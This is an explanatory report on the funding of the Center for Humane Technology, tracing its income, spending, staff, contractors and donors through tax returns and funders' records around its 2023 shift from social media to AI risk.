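# Funding of the Center for Humane Technology and its turn from social media to AI risk

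## The centre, its turn to AI, and the public records of its money

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) is a tax-exempt charity in San Francisco that campaigns against harms caused by how companies design and sell digital technology. Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando launched the centre in February 2018. For its first five years it worked mainly on social media. Since March 2023, when Harris and Raskin gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma", it has worked mainly on artificial intelligence (AI). The change raises the question of whether donors brought it about or gave because of it. Most of the public evidence comes from the centre's tax returns and its funders' records.

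### From "Time Well Spent" to "The Social Dilemma"

In the early 2010s Harris was a "design ethicist" at Google. His 2013 presentation, "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention", warned of technology companies' power over people's attention. It spread widely, and according to the Center for Humane Technology's *About Us* page it launched the "Time Well Spent" movement. Harris had developed that idea with James Williams and Joe Edelman, and he presented it at a TEDx event in Brussels in 2014. He argued that software should serve people's needs and values, whereas much of it aims to maximise the time they spend on it. He left Google at the end of 2015 to campaign.

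The centre launched publicly on 4 February 2018 as a group of former employees and associates of Google, Facebook and Mozilla, according to Quartz's *More Facebook and Google employees are joining the backlash against technology*. One of its first aims was to lobby for Senator Ed Markey's bill on research into technology's effects on children's health. A day later it announced its first campaign, "Truth About Tech", with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, whose *Common Sense Partners with the Center for Humane Technology* (2018) describes the aim as protecting young people from manipulation by the industry. The centre's tax return lists 2017 as its year of formation, the year before the public launch.

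Over the next four years the centre addressed the public, legislators and people who build software. It started a podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*, in 2019, and Harris testified before Congress. All three founders appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about the business model of social media that was released in September 2020 and watched by 38 million households in its first month. In 2022 the centre launched a free online course for designers and engineers, "Foundations of Humane Technology", which had about 10,000 participants by June. Throughout this work the centre argued that companies that depend on advertising compete for attention and so design products that are hard to put down, and that advice to individual users can do little while that incentive remains.

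### "The AI Dilemma"

In an interview with the podcaster Nate Hagens (The Great Simplification, *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript*, 2026), Harris dated the centre's turn to AI to January 2023, when he and Raskin got calls from people inside AI laboratories. The callers described an imminent large jump in capability (GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March) and a race between companies that was out of control. They wanted the two men to alert Washington and the public. Harris said that he had not really been following AI and asked why the people already working on AI safety did not have the situation under control. He and Raskin then interviewed about a hundred people, built a presentation from those interviews, and gave it in New York, Washington and San Francisco. Harris called the result "a full pivot" of the centre to AI.

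The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* page dates the insiders' approach to "the spring of 2023". January is more likely, because the talk took place on 9 March, after a round of interviews. Both accounts come from the centre, and neither names the insiders or mentions donors. An organisation telling its own story would have little reason to mention its donors, though.

Press coverage supports at least the timing of the turn. On the Center for Humane Technology's *Press & Media* page, the entries for January and February 2023 are about social media and people's habits with technology, and the entry for 5 March is an article on how to stop mindless scrolling. Two magazine pieces about AI follow on 10 March, one of them on an alarming "crash course" for a Washington audience. Almost every entry from then until September is about AI.

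On 9 March, the founders gave the version of the talk that became public to a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco, according to the video description reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The A.I. Dilemma*. Harris and Raskin began with three rules: a new technology creates new responsibilities, which the law has usually not caught up with; if the technology confers power, it starts a race; and if nobody coordinates the race, it ends in tragedy.

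They then applied the rules to social media, which they called humanity's "first contact" with AI. The platforms used "curation AI", software that picks the next post or video, and it had one simple goal, to keep people engaged. Harris and Raskin argued that this was enough to produce addiction, polarisation and shortened attention spans. By the time the harm was plain, media, elections and teenagers' social lives all depended on the platforms, which made the companies very hard to regulate. The second contact was with generative models, or "creation AI". Companies were racing to deploy these, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook. Harris and Raskin expected scams with cloned voices, automated attacks on software, mass persuasion, and a "race to intimacy" in which firms compete to supply a person's closest companion. They argued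 that society had to act before the new systems became as entangled in its institutions as the old ones.

The two speakers said they had not come to talk about what they called "the AGI apocalypse", in which a system smarter than humans improves itself and destroys them, though they thought it a real concern. Even so, near the start Harris told the audience that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI at 10% or more. He compared this to boarding a plane whose engineers gave it the same odds of crashing.

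On 24 March 2023 *The New York Times* published an essay by Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and that month Harris also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The centre's press list dates the video of the talk to 5 April. By 11 May it had passed 1.6 million views on YouTube, according to the centre's *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023), and the centre has since put the total at 3.6 million. The centre also says the talk informed briefings for state governors and emboldened safety teams in the industry, but its page on the talk offers no evidence for either claim.

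The extinction figure drew the most concrete criticism. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt examined data from the survey behind it, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2022. The group contacted people from two machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) responded. Only 162 received and answered the question about losing control of AI, and 81 of those gave a probability of 10% or more, so "half of AI researchers" referred to 81 people. The question also set no time limit and asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but the talk mentioned only extinction.

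Harris answered the point once, when the journalist Kara Swisher raised it in an interview. "Don't trust one survey," he told her, according to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023), which was closer to a concession than a defence. In May 2023 the centre published replies to five common objections, including that AI is "just a tool" and that slowing down would hand the lead to China, but it did not include the objection about the survey. A later survey by the same researchers supports the number better than it supports Harris's use of it. In 2023 between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The figure in the talk is near the top of that range, but it was based on far fewer people than the audience would have assumed.

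### The programme in 2026

By September 2026 the Center for Humane Technology's website had reversed its earlier order of subjects. The menu on its *Youth Toolkit* page lists two AI headings first among the issues and social media third. The toolkit, a set of lessons on social media for people aged 13 to 25, is under "Legacy Resources", along with the 2022 course. The page's description for search engines still includes "persuasive technology and social media" and does not mention AI.

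The Center for Humane Technology has not dropped social media, however. On its *Social Media in Society* page, the centre commits to further work on awareness, policy and design before turning to AI as "The Current Challenge". On its main AI page, *AI in Society*, social media comes last, as "The Ongoing Journey". That page divides the AI problem into five domains: relationships, work, the distribution of power, shared understanding of facts, and loss of human control over AI systems. Several of these extend the earlier campaign to a new technology. For example, the centre's complaint that chatbots foster emotional dependence to keep people talking resembles its earlier complaint about news feeds.

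The same mixture appears in the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap*, an April 2026 report with seven principles for building and governing AI. It calls for companies to owe the public a duty of care, for chatbots to stop exploiting users' attachment to them, and for internationally agreed limits on AI that could operate beyond human control. Harris also appears in another documentary, *The AI Doc*, released in March 2026. Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) quotes him as hoping that the film would do for AI what *The Social Dilemma* had done for social media.

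Harris denies that the two subjects are separate. He told Hagens that social media was "a little baby AI" that did one narrow thing and still damaged society. This account was already central to the talk in 2023, so he did not invent it afterwards, though it is useful to an organisation that has changed course. The overlap also makes the centre's funding harder to interpret. A donor who gave general support in 2021, which the centre could spend on any of its work, might have paid for the preparation of "The AI Dilemma" without choosing AI as a cause. Only part of the present programme would match the aim of a funder that wants to reduce catastrophic risk from AI.

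### How a charity's money becomes public

Most US charities above a modest size must file a public annual return, Form 990, with the federal tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The non-profit newsroom ProPublica collects these returns in a free database, and its *Center For Humane Technology* page covers the centre from its first return onwards. The centre's accounting year runs from July to June, and fiscal 2023 means July 2022 to June 2023.

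A Form 990 separates a charity's contributions (gifts and grants) from its fees and investment income. It also gives the charity's total spending, assets and debts. Assets minus debts are its net assets, a rough measure of its reserves. The form lists the pay of directors, officers and the best-paid staff, along with the five largest outside contractors that received more than $100,000. A reader can learn from it exactly what the centre paid Harris in a given year, but not who supplied the money.

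The IRS does receive that information. Charities report their large donors on an attachment called Schedule B. The threshold is $5,000 or, for many public charities, 2% of the year's contributions if that is more. But public charities, including the centre, may remove donors' names and addresses from the copy they show to the public. Defenders of this rule usually argue that donors to unpopular causes could otherwise face harassment. In 2021 the Supreme Court accepted a version of that argument when it stopped California from demanding every charity's Schedule B for the state's own files. The rule also prevents outsiders from checking who funds a campaign, whatever its cause.

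Readers can still identify some of the centre's funders by searching for its name in the funders' own tax returns. A private foundation, which usually gets its money from one person, family or company, files Form 990-PF and must list every grant with the recipient and the amount. Public charities that make grants must also name the US organisations to which they gave more than $5,000. A few funders voluntarily publish databases of their grants. Individuals who give directly do not appear in any of these sources. A limited liability company, which some wealthy donors prefer to use for their giving, appears only if it chooses to publish its grants.

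Donor-advised funds leave another kind of gap in the public records. The donor pays money into an account at a sponsoring charity, often one set up by an investment firm or a community foundation, and takes the tax deduction immediately. The donor recommends a grant later, possibly years later. By then the sponsor legally owns the money, so it reports the grant as its own. The records therefore show the amount and year of the sponsor's payment to the centre, but usually not the donor's name.

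Even where the donors are known, a charity's annual contributions may not show when it received the money. Under the accounting rules that most larger charities follow, an unconditional promise counts in full in the year the donor makes it, less a small discount for the wait. A promise that depends on a condition, such as raising a matching sum, counts only once the charity has met the condition. Suppose a foundation promises a charity $3 million without conditions, in three yearly payments of $1 million, and the charity spends $1 million a year. Its return will show a surplus of about $2 million in the first year and a deficit of about $1 million in each of the next two, even though it receives as much cash as it spends each year. The centre's contributions more than quadrupled in fiscal 2023, and that total may include money promised for later years. The total also does not separate gifts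 made before the talk of 9 March, in the ninth month of that fiscal year, from gifts made after it.

The returns also become public late. A charity whose year ends in June has until mid-November to file, and an automatic extension moves the deadline to the following May. The IRS then has to process and release the return. In December 2025, the latest year on ProPublica's page for the centre ended in June 2024.

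## Income, spending and reserves in the tax returns

The centre's return for fiscal 2025 is also available on Siviq, a website that republishes charities' returns from the IRS's electronic files. Its opening balance exactly matches the closing balance that ProPublica shows for June 2024. Some other websites that summarise charity data put the centre's 2025 revenue at $1.8 million, which is inconsistent with the return. The centre spent $5.81 million that year, so with revenue of $1.8 million its net assets would have fallen by about $4 million, but they fell by only $21,759. Fiscal 2026 ended in June 2026, and with the usual extension the centre need not file a return for it until May 2027.

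The table gives the centre's finances in millions of dollars. The figures for 2018 to 2024 come from ProPublica, and those for 2025 come from Siviq.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Contributions | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2019 | 2.93 | 2.85 | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 2020 | 5.25 | 5.19 | 3.40 | 1.85 | 3.18 |
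| 2021 | 3.50 | 3.09 | 3.03 | 0.47 | 3.65 |
| 2022 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 3.36 | −1.03 | 2.62 |
| 2023 | 9.46 | 9.61 | 3.32 | 6.14 | 8.76 |
| 2024 | 3.58 | 3.29 | 6.33 | −2.75 | 6.01 |
| 2025 | 5.79 | 5.40 | 5.81 | −0.02 | 5.99 |

Contributions exceed revenue in 2023 because the centre lost $154,799 on asset sales that year, and the tax form subtracts such a loss from revenue.

### Growth to 2020 and decline to 2022

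The centre's revenue rose almost sixfold between fiscal 2018 and fiscal 2020, and gifts supplied at least 97% of it in each of those years. In each of its first four years, the centre spent less than it took in, and by June 2021 it had net assets of $3.65 million.

Revenue peaked before the centre reached its largest audience, through the film *The Social Dilemma*. The film came out early in fiscal 2021, and contributions fell by 40% that year, while fees rose from $51,500 to $400,430. Speaking invitations that followed the film probably explain the increase, since the centre labelled its fee income for the following year "speaking fees".

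Contributions fell again in fiscal 2022, and the centre ran its first deficit, of $1.03 million. About half of that deficit reflects the accounting for pledges, which the centre had counted as revenue when donors promised them. Unpaid pledges fell from $807,780 to $300,000 during the year, according to the fiscal 2022 return, which Siviq also republishes. Cash and savings fell by only $536,000, to $2.33 million. Almost all of the decline in net assets was in money that donors had restricted to a particular purpose or period.

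In June 2022 the centre's net assets equalled 9.4 months of spending at that year's rate, so it was in no immediate danger. But revenue had more than halved in two years, and another deficit of the same size would have left less than six months of spending in reserve. By late 2022 the centre had good reason to look for new money, whatever subject it worked on.

Such swings are common at charities that, like the centre, depend on a few large gifts. To show broad public support, a charity must add up how much each private donor gave over five years in excess of 2% of the charity's total support for that period. For fiscal 2018 to 2022, the centre's threshold was about $285,000 per donor, and the excess came to $4.43 million, or 31% of all contributions. The calculation leaves out gifts from most other public charities, including the sponsors of donor-advised funds, so this figure may understate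 the centre's dependence on large donors.

### The jump in fiscal 2023

Contributions then rose from $2.25 million to $9.61 million in one year, while spending fell slightly to $3.32 million. Little of the rise came from unpaid pledges. Donors owed the centre $500,000 on 30 June 2023, so it had already received at least $9.1 million of the year's contributions.

About half of the centre's contributions in fiscal 2023 came as property rather than money. According to Intellispect, another website that republishes data from charities' returns, the centre valued these non-cash gifts at $4,903,833. Such gifts are usually shares, though donors also give cryptocurrency and real estate. They were unusual for the centre, which reported no more than $25,000 of them in either fiscal 2022 or fiscal 2025. The 2023 non-cash gifts account for two-thirds of the increase in contributions from 2022. The remaining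 gifts and pledges came to $4.71 million, which was more than double the 2022 total but less than the centre raised in 2020.

The non-cash gifts are also the best explanation for the loss on asset sales. The centre held no securities or other property in June 2022 or June 2023, so it must have both acquired and sold the assets between those dates. A charity records donated property at its market value on the day it receives it, and takes a loss if it later sells the property for less. The $154,799 loss equals about 3% of the value of the non-cash gifts, a plausible drop if the centre received listed shares and sold them soon afterwards. Its savings grew from $2.03 million to $7.99 million over the same year, which fits a quick sale. The main pages of the return do not show what the property was or how many donors gave it.

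The annual totals do not show when these gifts were made, which matters more than their form. The fiscal year began six months before the calls from AI laboratories and ended less than four months after the talk "The AI Dilemma". Donors who gave in the autumn of 2022 were supporting a campaign about social media, while those who gave in May 2023 had probably heard about the talk.

The annual figures are compatible with the gifts arriving either before or after the turn. Many wealthy Americans give shares in December to claim that calendar year's tax deduction, so some of the non-cash gifts may have arrived before the turn. But contributions had fallen for two years and then more than quadrupled in the year of the talk, as one would expect if the talk had drawn in new donors.

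The tax returns show that the centre could have prepared the talk without a larger budget. It started fiscal 2023 with $2.33 million in cash and savings. At that year's average spending of about $277,000 a month, this would have lasted until about mid-March 2023 without further donations. Private promises of money could still have encouraged the founders to change subject, but the centre did not increase its spending until after the year in which it turned to AI.

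The centre had $8.76 million in net assets in June 2023, of which $8.26 million was free of donor restrictions, so it could legally have spent that $8.26 million on social media, AI or anything else within its charitable mission. A donor may have had a private understanding with the founders about its use, which would not appear in these figures.

### Higher spending a year later

The centre began to use the money in fiscal 2024. Spending rose by 91%, to $6.33 million, while contributions fell by two-thirds, and the centre covered the resulting $2.75 million deficit from its reserves. Read alongside the 2023 return, the deficit looks more like delayed spending of the previous year's gifts than a sign of financial trouble, which the 2024 return alone might suggest.

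The centre invested much of the money it had not yet spent, and by June 2024 it held $5.44 million in publicly traded securities. It reported investment income for the first time that year, earning $291,297, and earned another $197,107 the next year, so part of its later revenue was a return on money from 2023.

In fiscal 2025 contributions recovered to $5.40 million, their second-highest level, and spending fell by 8%. The deficit was only $21,759, but that result depended on gifts that the centre could not use freely. Net assets with donor restrictions rose by $800,095 to $895,095, the highest at any year end since June 2021. The centre was still drawing on its general reserves, and its unrestricted net assets fell by $821,854.

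The $8.76 million in reserves in June 2023 would have covered almost 32 months of spending at that year's rate, but less than 17 months at the following year's rate. By June 2025 the centre had enough for 12.4 months, or 10.5 months counting only unrestricted money. Its reserves covered about three months more than in June 2022, even though its annual spending had grown by 73%. It had used 45% of the 2023 surplus.

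### Average income before and after the turn

Revenue averaged $3.69 million a year in fiscal 2020 to 2022 and $6.27 million in fiscal 2023 to 2025, an increase of 70%. But half of the revenue in the later period came in 2023. Revenue in 2024 and 2025 averaged $4.68 million, 27% above the 2020 to 2022 average. US consumer prices rose by roughly a sixth between 2020 to 2022 and 2024 to 2025, so after inflation the increase is less than a tenth.

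The centre also received ordinary gifts in 2023. Excluding only the non-cash gifts and the loss on asset sales, its revenue that year was $4.71 million. The average for 2023 to 2025 is then $4.69 million, almost the same as for 2024 and 2025 alone. With or without 2023, the centre's usual income since its turn to AI risk has been about $4.7 million a year, in addition to one exceptional set of gifts.

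The size of the increase also depends on which earlier years are counted. Fiscal 2020 raises the earlier average much as 2023 raises the later one. Without fiscal 2020, revenue before the turn averaged $2.91 million, and the 2024–25 average is 61% higher. That comparison is imperfect too, because the centre had booked some of the money it received in 2022 as revenue in earlier years. Income probably rose after the turn, but by much less than the 2023 figure suggests.

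The rise in spending is easier to establish because it does not depend on a single unusual year. Spending averaged $3.26 million a year from 2020 to 2022 and $6.07 million a year in 2024 and 2025, an increase of 86%. Over those last two years the centre spent $2.77 million more than it took in, using gifts it had received in 2023 to cover the difference. Its revenue in 2024 and 2025 alone would have supported a budget about a quarter smaller.

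## What the centre spent its money on

Most of the additional spending after the turn to AI went on staff and outside firms. The table shows the centre's costs in thousands of dollars. The figures for fiscal 2022 and 2025 come from the returns on Siviq, and those for 2024 from the prior-year column of the 2025 return. "Other costs" include consultants, rent, travel and software.

| Type of cost | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
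|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 2,065 | 2,955 | 3,605 |
| Other costs | 1,246 | 2,946 | 2,014 |
| Grants to others | 0 | 395 | 0 |
| Outside fundraisers | 47 | 33 | 188 |
| Total | 3,358 | 6,329 | 5,807 |

Between 2022 and 2024, costs other than pay and grants more than doubled, accounting for 57% of the rise in total spending. Pay accounted for 30% and grants for 13%. The following year, the centre cut other costs by almost a third, made no grants and spent 22% more on pay. It seems to have bought services first and hired staff later, as an organisation with a sudden surplus might.

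ProPublica's summary of the 2024 return does not itemise the $2.95 million in other costs. In fiscal 2021, 2022 and 2025, between 66% and 84% of other costs were fees for outside services other than lawyers, accountants and fundraisers. At the same proportions, those fees would have been $1.9 million to $2.5 million in 2024, compared with $1.33 million in 2025.

The $395,000 in grants was also unusual, since the centre made none in fiscal 2021, 2022 or 2025. Neither ProPublica's summary nor the following year's return names the recipients. The full 2024 return should list the larger US organisations among them, but the total can also include grants to individuals and to recipients abroad. The total alone is not evidence that the centre was funding other AI groups.

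### Staff and pay

The centre turned to AI risk before it expanded its staff. It spent $1.83 million on wages in both fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2023, so its spending on staff was about flat in the months around the talk "The AI Dilemma". Wages then rose to $2.54 million in 2024 and $3.10 million in 2025.

The centre reported 22 employees in its 2025 return. Cause IQ, a commercial database of charities, gives 16 for fiscal 2023. The 2022 return lists only nine, which looks too low because the figure was 15 the year before and the wage bill hardly changed the year after, so 16 is a safer starting point for measuring growth. The number of people earning more than $100,000 rose from six in the 2022 return to 12 in the 2025 one.

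The centre paid its directors, officers and key employees $840,645 in 2025, only 3% more than in 2022, although the posts in that group vary from year to year. Wages for everyone else more than doubled over the same period, to $2.26 million.

Harris's salary stayed between $243,000 and $250,000 in every return from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2025. The highest-paid employee in the 2025 return was Daniel Barcay, the executive director, at $273,514 before benefits. Randima Fernando, who held that title in the 2024 return, is not on the 2025 pay list.

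Raskin's position changed more. The fiscal 2021 return lists a $140,000 payment to him as an outside consultant. The 2022 return does not list him among the employees or contractors paid more than $100,000, but the 2024 return lists him as a "program advisor" with a salary of $210,346. Form 990 reports individual pay by calendar year, so that salary is for 2023, the year of the talk. It rose to $239,863 the following year.

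Policy work also became more prominent among the better-paid posts. The centre's 2021 return already lists a head of policy, Elizabeth Renieris, who earned $107,440, but none of the six people above $100,000 in the 2022 return had a policy title. Camille Carlton appears in fiscal 2023 as senior policy and communications manager, on $135,736, and in the 2025 return as policy director, on $181,711. Casey Mock, the chief of staff, earned $199,902 and also spoke for the centre on legislation. The centre may have hired junior policy staff too, but they would not appear on the form.

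Staff growth also raised other costs. The centre spent $214,787 on occupancy (mainly rent) in fiscal 2025, up from $8,747 in 2022. Travel spending roughly doubled, to $144,703.

### Communications firms and fundraisers

The five largest contractors listed in the centre's 2025 return received a total of $1.12 million in calendar year 2024. The form uses calendar years for both contractor payments and salaries.

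| Contractor | Service, as the centre described it | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | Communications | $435,104 |
| Holland & Knight | Legal & strategy | $329,483 |
| Adfero | Communications | $144,000 |
| Sunshine Sachs | Comms & mobilization | $109,653 |
| Sasha Fegan | Communications | $103,922 |

The four communications contractors received $792,679. In the 2022 return, the only contractor of any kind above the $100,000 reporting threshold was again Bryson Gillette, which received $329,610 for communications. The centre therefore relied on paid publicity before it took up AI, and afterwards it bought more from more firms. However, "communications" covers more than press relations. The payment to Fegan, the executive producer of the centre's podcast, was probably part of the cost of making the show.

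Holland & Knight is a large law firm that also lobbies in Washington. Its bill of $329,483 is more than four times the centre's total legal fees for fiscal 2025 ($77,665). The centre may have recorded most of the bill as another kind of service, or the firm may have done much of the work in the first half of 2024, before that fiscal year began. "Legal & strategy" could mean advice on legislation, on lawsuits or on the centre's own affairs.

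The centre paid professional fundraisers $187,989 in fiscal 2025, up from $32,742 in 2024 and far more than in any other year in its returns. Contributions rose by $2.11 million in the same year, but the returns do not show which gifts, if any, came from the fundraisers' work. The earlier jump in contributions, in fiscal 2023, had little to do with paid fundraisers. The centre paid them $59,494 that year, only about $12,000 more than the year before.

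Fundraising, including staff time and other costs, made up 8% of the centre's spending in fiscal 2025. Management made up 11%, and programmes made up the remaining 81%, or $4.70 million. The programme share was 80% in 2021 and 75% in 2022. Charities divide their spending into these categories themselves, partly by estimating how employees spend their time, so small changes in the shares mean little.

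### Lobbying, policy and lawsuits

The centre answered "yes" to the lobbying question on Form 990 in fiscal 2021, 2022 and 2025. As printed in another charity's return, *2024 IRS Form 990 (Filed)*, the question covers both charities that lobbied and those that had a "501(h) election" in effect, so a "yes" does not by itself show that the centre lobbied. Under that election, the IRS judges lobbying by how much the charity spends on it, using a fixed scale. Without the election, the charity must keep lobbying to an insubstantial part of its activities, which is a much vaguer test.

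A "yes" therefore does not prove that the centre lobbied in a given year. The centre also answered "yes" before 2023, so the answer is not evidence of its turn to AI. Lobbying amounts are reported in a separate schedule, and Siviq's summary of the 2025 return does not include one. If the centre had made the election, the scale would have allowed it to spend a little over $400,000 on lobbying that year before it owed a penalty tax. In all three years, the centre entered zero on the main return's line for fees paid to outside lobbyists, which does not cover lobbying by its own staff.

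Much policy work does not count as lobbying. Tax law defines lobbying as an attempt to influence legislation, and it exempts nonpartisan analysis, as well as testimony that a legislative committee has requested in writing. A charity can publish a model for AI regulation, brief officials on it and testify about it by invitation while reporting little or no lobbying.

The centre now describes policy and public awareness as its two main methods. In the profile it manages on the ratings site Charity Navigator, it calls for liability, duties of care and whistleblower protections to apply to current technologies, "including AI". Spending on this work goes mostly to salaries, consultants and travel, which the centre's returns do not break down by subject.

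The centre has also supported lawsuits over AI chatbots. For example, it advised the lawyers for Megan Garcia, who sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Garcia sued early in the centre's 2025 fiscal year. That year, the centre made no grants and assigned only $8,304 of its legal fees to programmes, so it probably did not pay much of the cost of litigation. It more likely contributed expertise and publicity, paid for through salaries and communications contracts.

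### Why the returns give no figure for AI

The centre's 2025 Form 990 return does not show how much it spent on AI, because it lists all $4,697,128 of programme spending under a single programme. Charities use the form, reproduced in Partnership on AI's *2024 990 form* (2026), to describe their three largest programmes and give the expenses of each, so a charity that treated AI and social media as separate programmes would report two amounts. The centre also reported a single programme in fiscal 2021 and 2022, so it did not adopt this practice to obscure the turn to AI.

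The programme description in the centre's 2025 return does not mention AI. It lists the centre's podcast, online course and toolkits, and the centre still wrote that it sounds the alarm about "a broken tech system that profits from peoples attention". The text is identical to the description in the 2022 return, and Cause IQ reproduces it for 2023. The centre had rewritten the description between the 2021 and 2022 returns, dropping a passage about "the social media crisis", but did not revise it after turning to AI.

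Other parts of the 2025 return are more current. The mission summary refers to "today's most consequential technologies, such as AI and social media", whereas the 2022 version mentioned neither. The centre also wrote in the supplementary notes, "We've increased our work on AI education and Policy", probably in answer to the form's question about significant changes to programmes. This supports the centre's public account of its work, but "increased" could describe a small addition or a near-complete replacement.

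Separating spending on social media from spending on AI would be difficult even with the centre's internal accounts, because the same people worked on both. The centre's press list includes an article of 22 January 2024 about AI regulation in Virginia and Vermont that featured Carlton. Nine days later Carlton was on television discussing a Senate hearing on social media and child safety. In mid-February Carlton and Mock appeared in an article about whether Vermont legislators could restrain technology companies to protect children. The centre could have asked staff to record their hours by subject, but some work, such as a proposal to make companies liable for harmful products, would serve both campaigns.

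Gifts for named projects do not show how much the centre spent on AI. For example, in 2025 the Packard Foundation set aside $150,000 of a three-year grant for a map of promising ways to make technology more humane, a project not limited to AI.

As a rough estimate from the totals, AI could have taken anything from about half to nearly all of the centre's $4.70 million in programme spending in 2025. In fiscal 2022, when the centre worked mainly on social media, it spent $2.53 million on programmes. If it had spent the same amount on social media in 2025, $2.17 million would have been left for AI. The true figure was probably higher, because the centre's public work was by then largely about AI, but it was below the full $4.70 million because the centre still worked on children's safety online.

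The estimate does not cover the centre's most recent work. For example, any spending on *The AI Roadmap* after June 2025 will appear only in later returns.

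## Who gave the money, according to funders' records

The centre's large named donors changed completely around the time of its turn to AI. Grantable, a website that compiles grants from funders' tax returns, lists 61 organisations that gave to the centre between 2020 and 2025. The table combines these figures with funders' own records and shows donors that gave at least $300,000 in total. Amounts are in thousands of dollars. The table leaves out community foundations and sponsors of donor-advised funds, which mostly pass on other people's money.

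| Donor | To 2022 | From 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Society | 1,000 | 0 |
| Omidyar Network | 800 | 0 |
| Craig Newmark Foundation | 700 | 0 |
| Ford Foundation | 600 | 0 |
| Jesse W. Couch Charitable Foundation | 300 | 0 |
| Lavin Family Foundation | 0 | 1,000 |
| Packard Foundation | 0 | 600 |
| Future of Life Institute | 0 | 500 |
| Jaan Tallinn | 0 | 468 |
| Porticus | 0 | 300 |

None of the ten donors appears in both columns. Of the five newer donors, only the Future of Life Institute and Tallinn are AI-risk funders, meaning that they aim to reduce catastrophic or existential risk from AI.

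### The donors of the social media years

The earliest grants supported work on social media and product design. In August 2018 the Ford Foundation approved $100,000 in general support, to bring about "a rapid, coordinated change among technology companies" through advocacy, design standards, education and policy proposals. The next month the Hewlett Foundation gave $125,000 for a year of planning with researchers who studied social media's effect on democracy. Hewlett lists no other grant to the centre.

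Ford used the same wording for its next grant. It approved $250,000 in November 2020, added $250,000 in June 2022 and set the grant to end that December, a month before the calls from AI laboratories that Harris describes.

Three other funders gave larger sums in 2020 and 2021. The Foundation to Promote Open Society, part of George Soros's philanthropic network, made two grants totalling $1 million. Omidyar Network, set up by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, gave $400,000 in each year for general operations, according to Granted AI, another website that compiles foundation grants. The foundation of Craigslist's founder, Craig Newmark, gave $500,000 for general purposes in 2020 and $200,000 the next year. Together with Ford's second grant, these gifts came to $3.0 million, equal to more than a quarter of the centre's contributions for fiscal 2020 to 2022.

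Grantable shows no later gift from any of the four. The centre is also missing from Omidyar Network's list of current investments, which runs to March 2024. Omidyar was still funding other groups in the field in 2023. It approved $7.5 million in March for Reset, which campaigns on the harms of digital platforms, and $100,000 in June for the AI Now Institute, a policy research group.

Open Society, Omidyar and Newmark cannot have left because of the centre's turn to AI, since their last recorded grants date from 2021. Their departure helps explain why contributions had fallen so far by fiscal 2022, when the centre was still working mainly on social media. Ford's case is less clear, because its grant ended just before the turn and it might have declined to renew for any number of reasons.

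Some smaller donors kept giving. The Argosy Foundation gave $75,000 for a "misinformation project" in 2022 and another $75,000 for general support in 2024. The VBS Foundation made five grants between 2020 and 2024, totalling $290,000. Others stopped, including the Park Foundation, whose *Grants Awarded* page lists $25,000 in 2021 and $45,000 in 2022, both from its democracy programme.

### New donors from 2023

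The Lavin Family Foundation gave $1 million in 2023, the largest recorded grant from a named donor since the centre turned to AI risk. The grant's stated purpose is only "Science & Technology", which would fit either the social media campaign or the AI one.

Porticus, a foundation that gave $300,000 the same year, described its grant more specifically, as "core mission support and the AI Dilemma". The wording fits a donor that had heard the talk and wanted to help spread it, but the grant could also have paid for preparing the talk. The grant record gives only the year, so it doesn't show which came first.

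Other new donors supported the centre's older causes, in one case alongside AI. The Li Lu Foundation gave $100,000 in 2023 for technology that strengthens well-being, democracy and the "shared information environment", a phrase the centre had used in its tax returns before it took up AI. The Hug Morenz Foundation for Media Literacy has given $50,000 a year since 2023 for media literacy. In 2024 the John Sperling Foundation gave $100,000 for "election integrity and AI work".

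In 2024 the Johanna A. Favrot Fund gave a smaller grant of $45,000 towards hiring and systems for receiving and answering inquiries. The grant may reflect the demand that followed the talk.

In 2025 the Packard Foundation awarded the centre $600,000 over three years, from its programme on democracy, rights and governance. Of this, $450,000 is general support and $150,000 is for the map of promising interventions. The centre may not have counted the grant in fiscal 2025. Donors owed it only $222,000 in June 2025, and two years of Packard's payments would come to $400,000 if the foundation pays in equal annual instalments.

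Among the larger grants since 2023, only those from Porticus, Sperling and the Future of Life Institute have stated purposes that mention AI. These grants total $900,000, though grants for general support may also have paid for work on AI.

### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US charity that tries to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, above all AI. It organised the March 2023 pause letter that Harris signed. That year it also recommended $500,000 for the centre. FLI gives the purpose as "AI-related policy work and messaging cohesion within the AI xrisk community". "Xrisk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe.

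FLI published its page about the grant on 19 October 2023, more than seven months after the talk "The AI Dilemma", but it probably made the award earlier. FLI's *Foresight Institute* (2023) page, about an unrelated grant, has the same publication date, which suggests that staff posted several grants together. FLI's *2023 Grants* page dates the awards only to 2023, and its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists the grant without a month. FLI therefore made the award between January and 19 October.

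According to the centre's accounts, donors owed it $500,000 on 30 June 2023, and about $500,000 of its net assets carried donor restrictions. Both figures match a promised FLI grant for a specific purpose. If they refer to that grant, FLI had committed the money by then. But $500,000 is a common grant size, and another donor could account for either figure.

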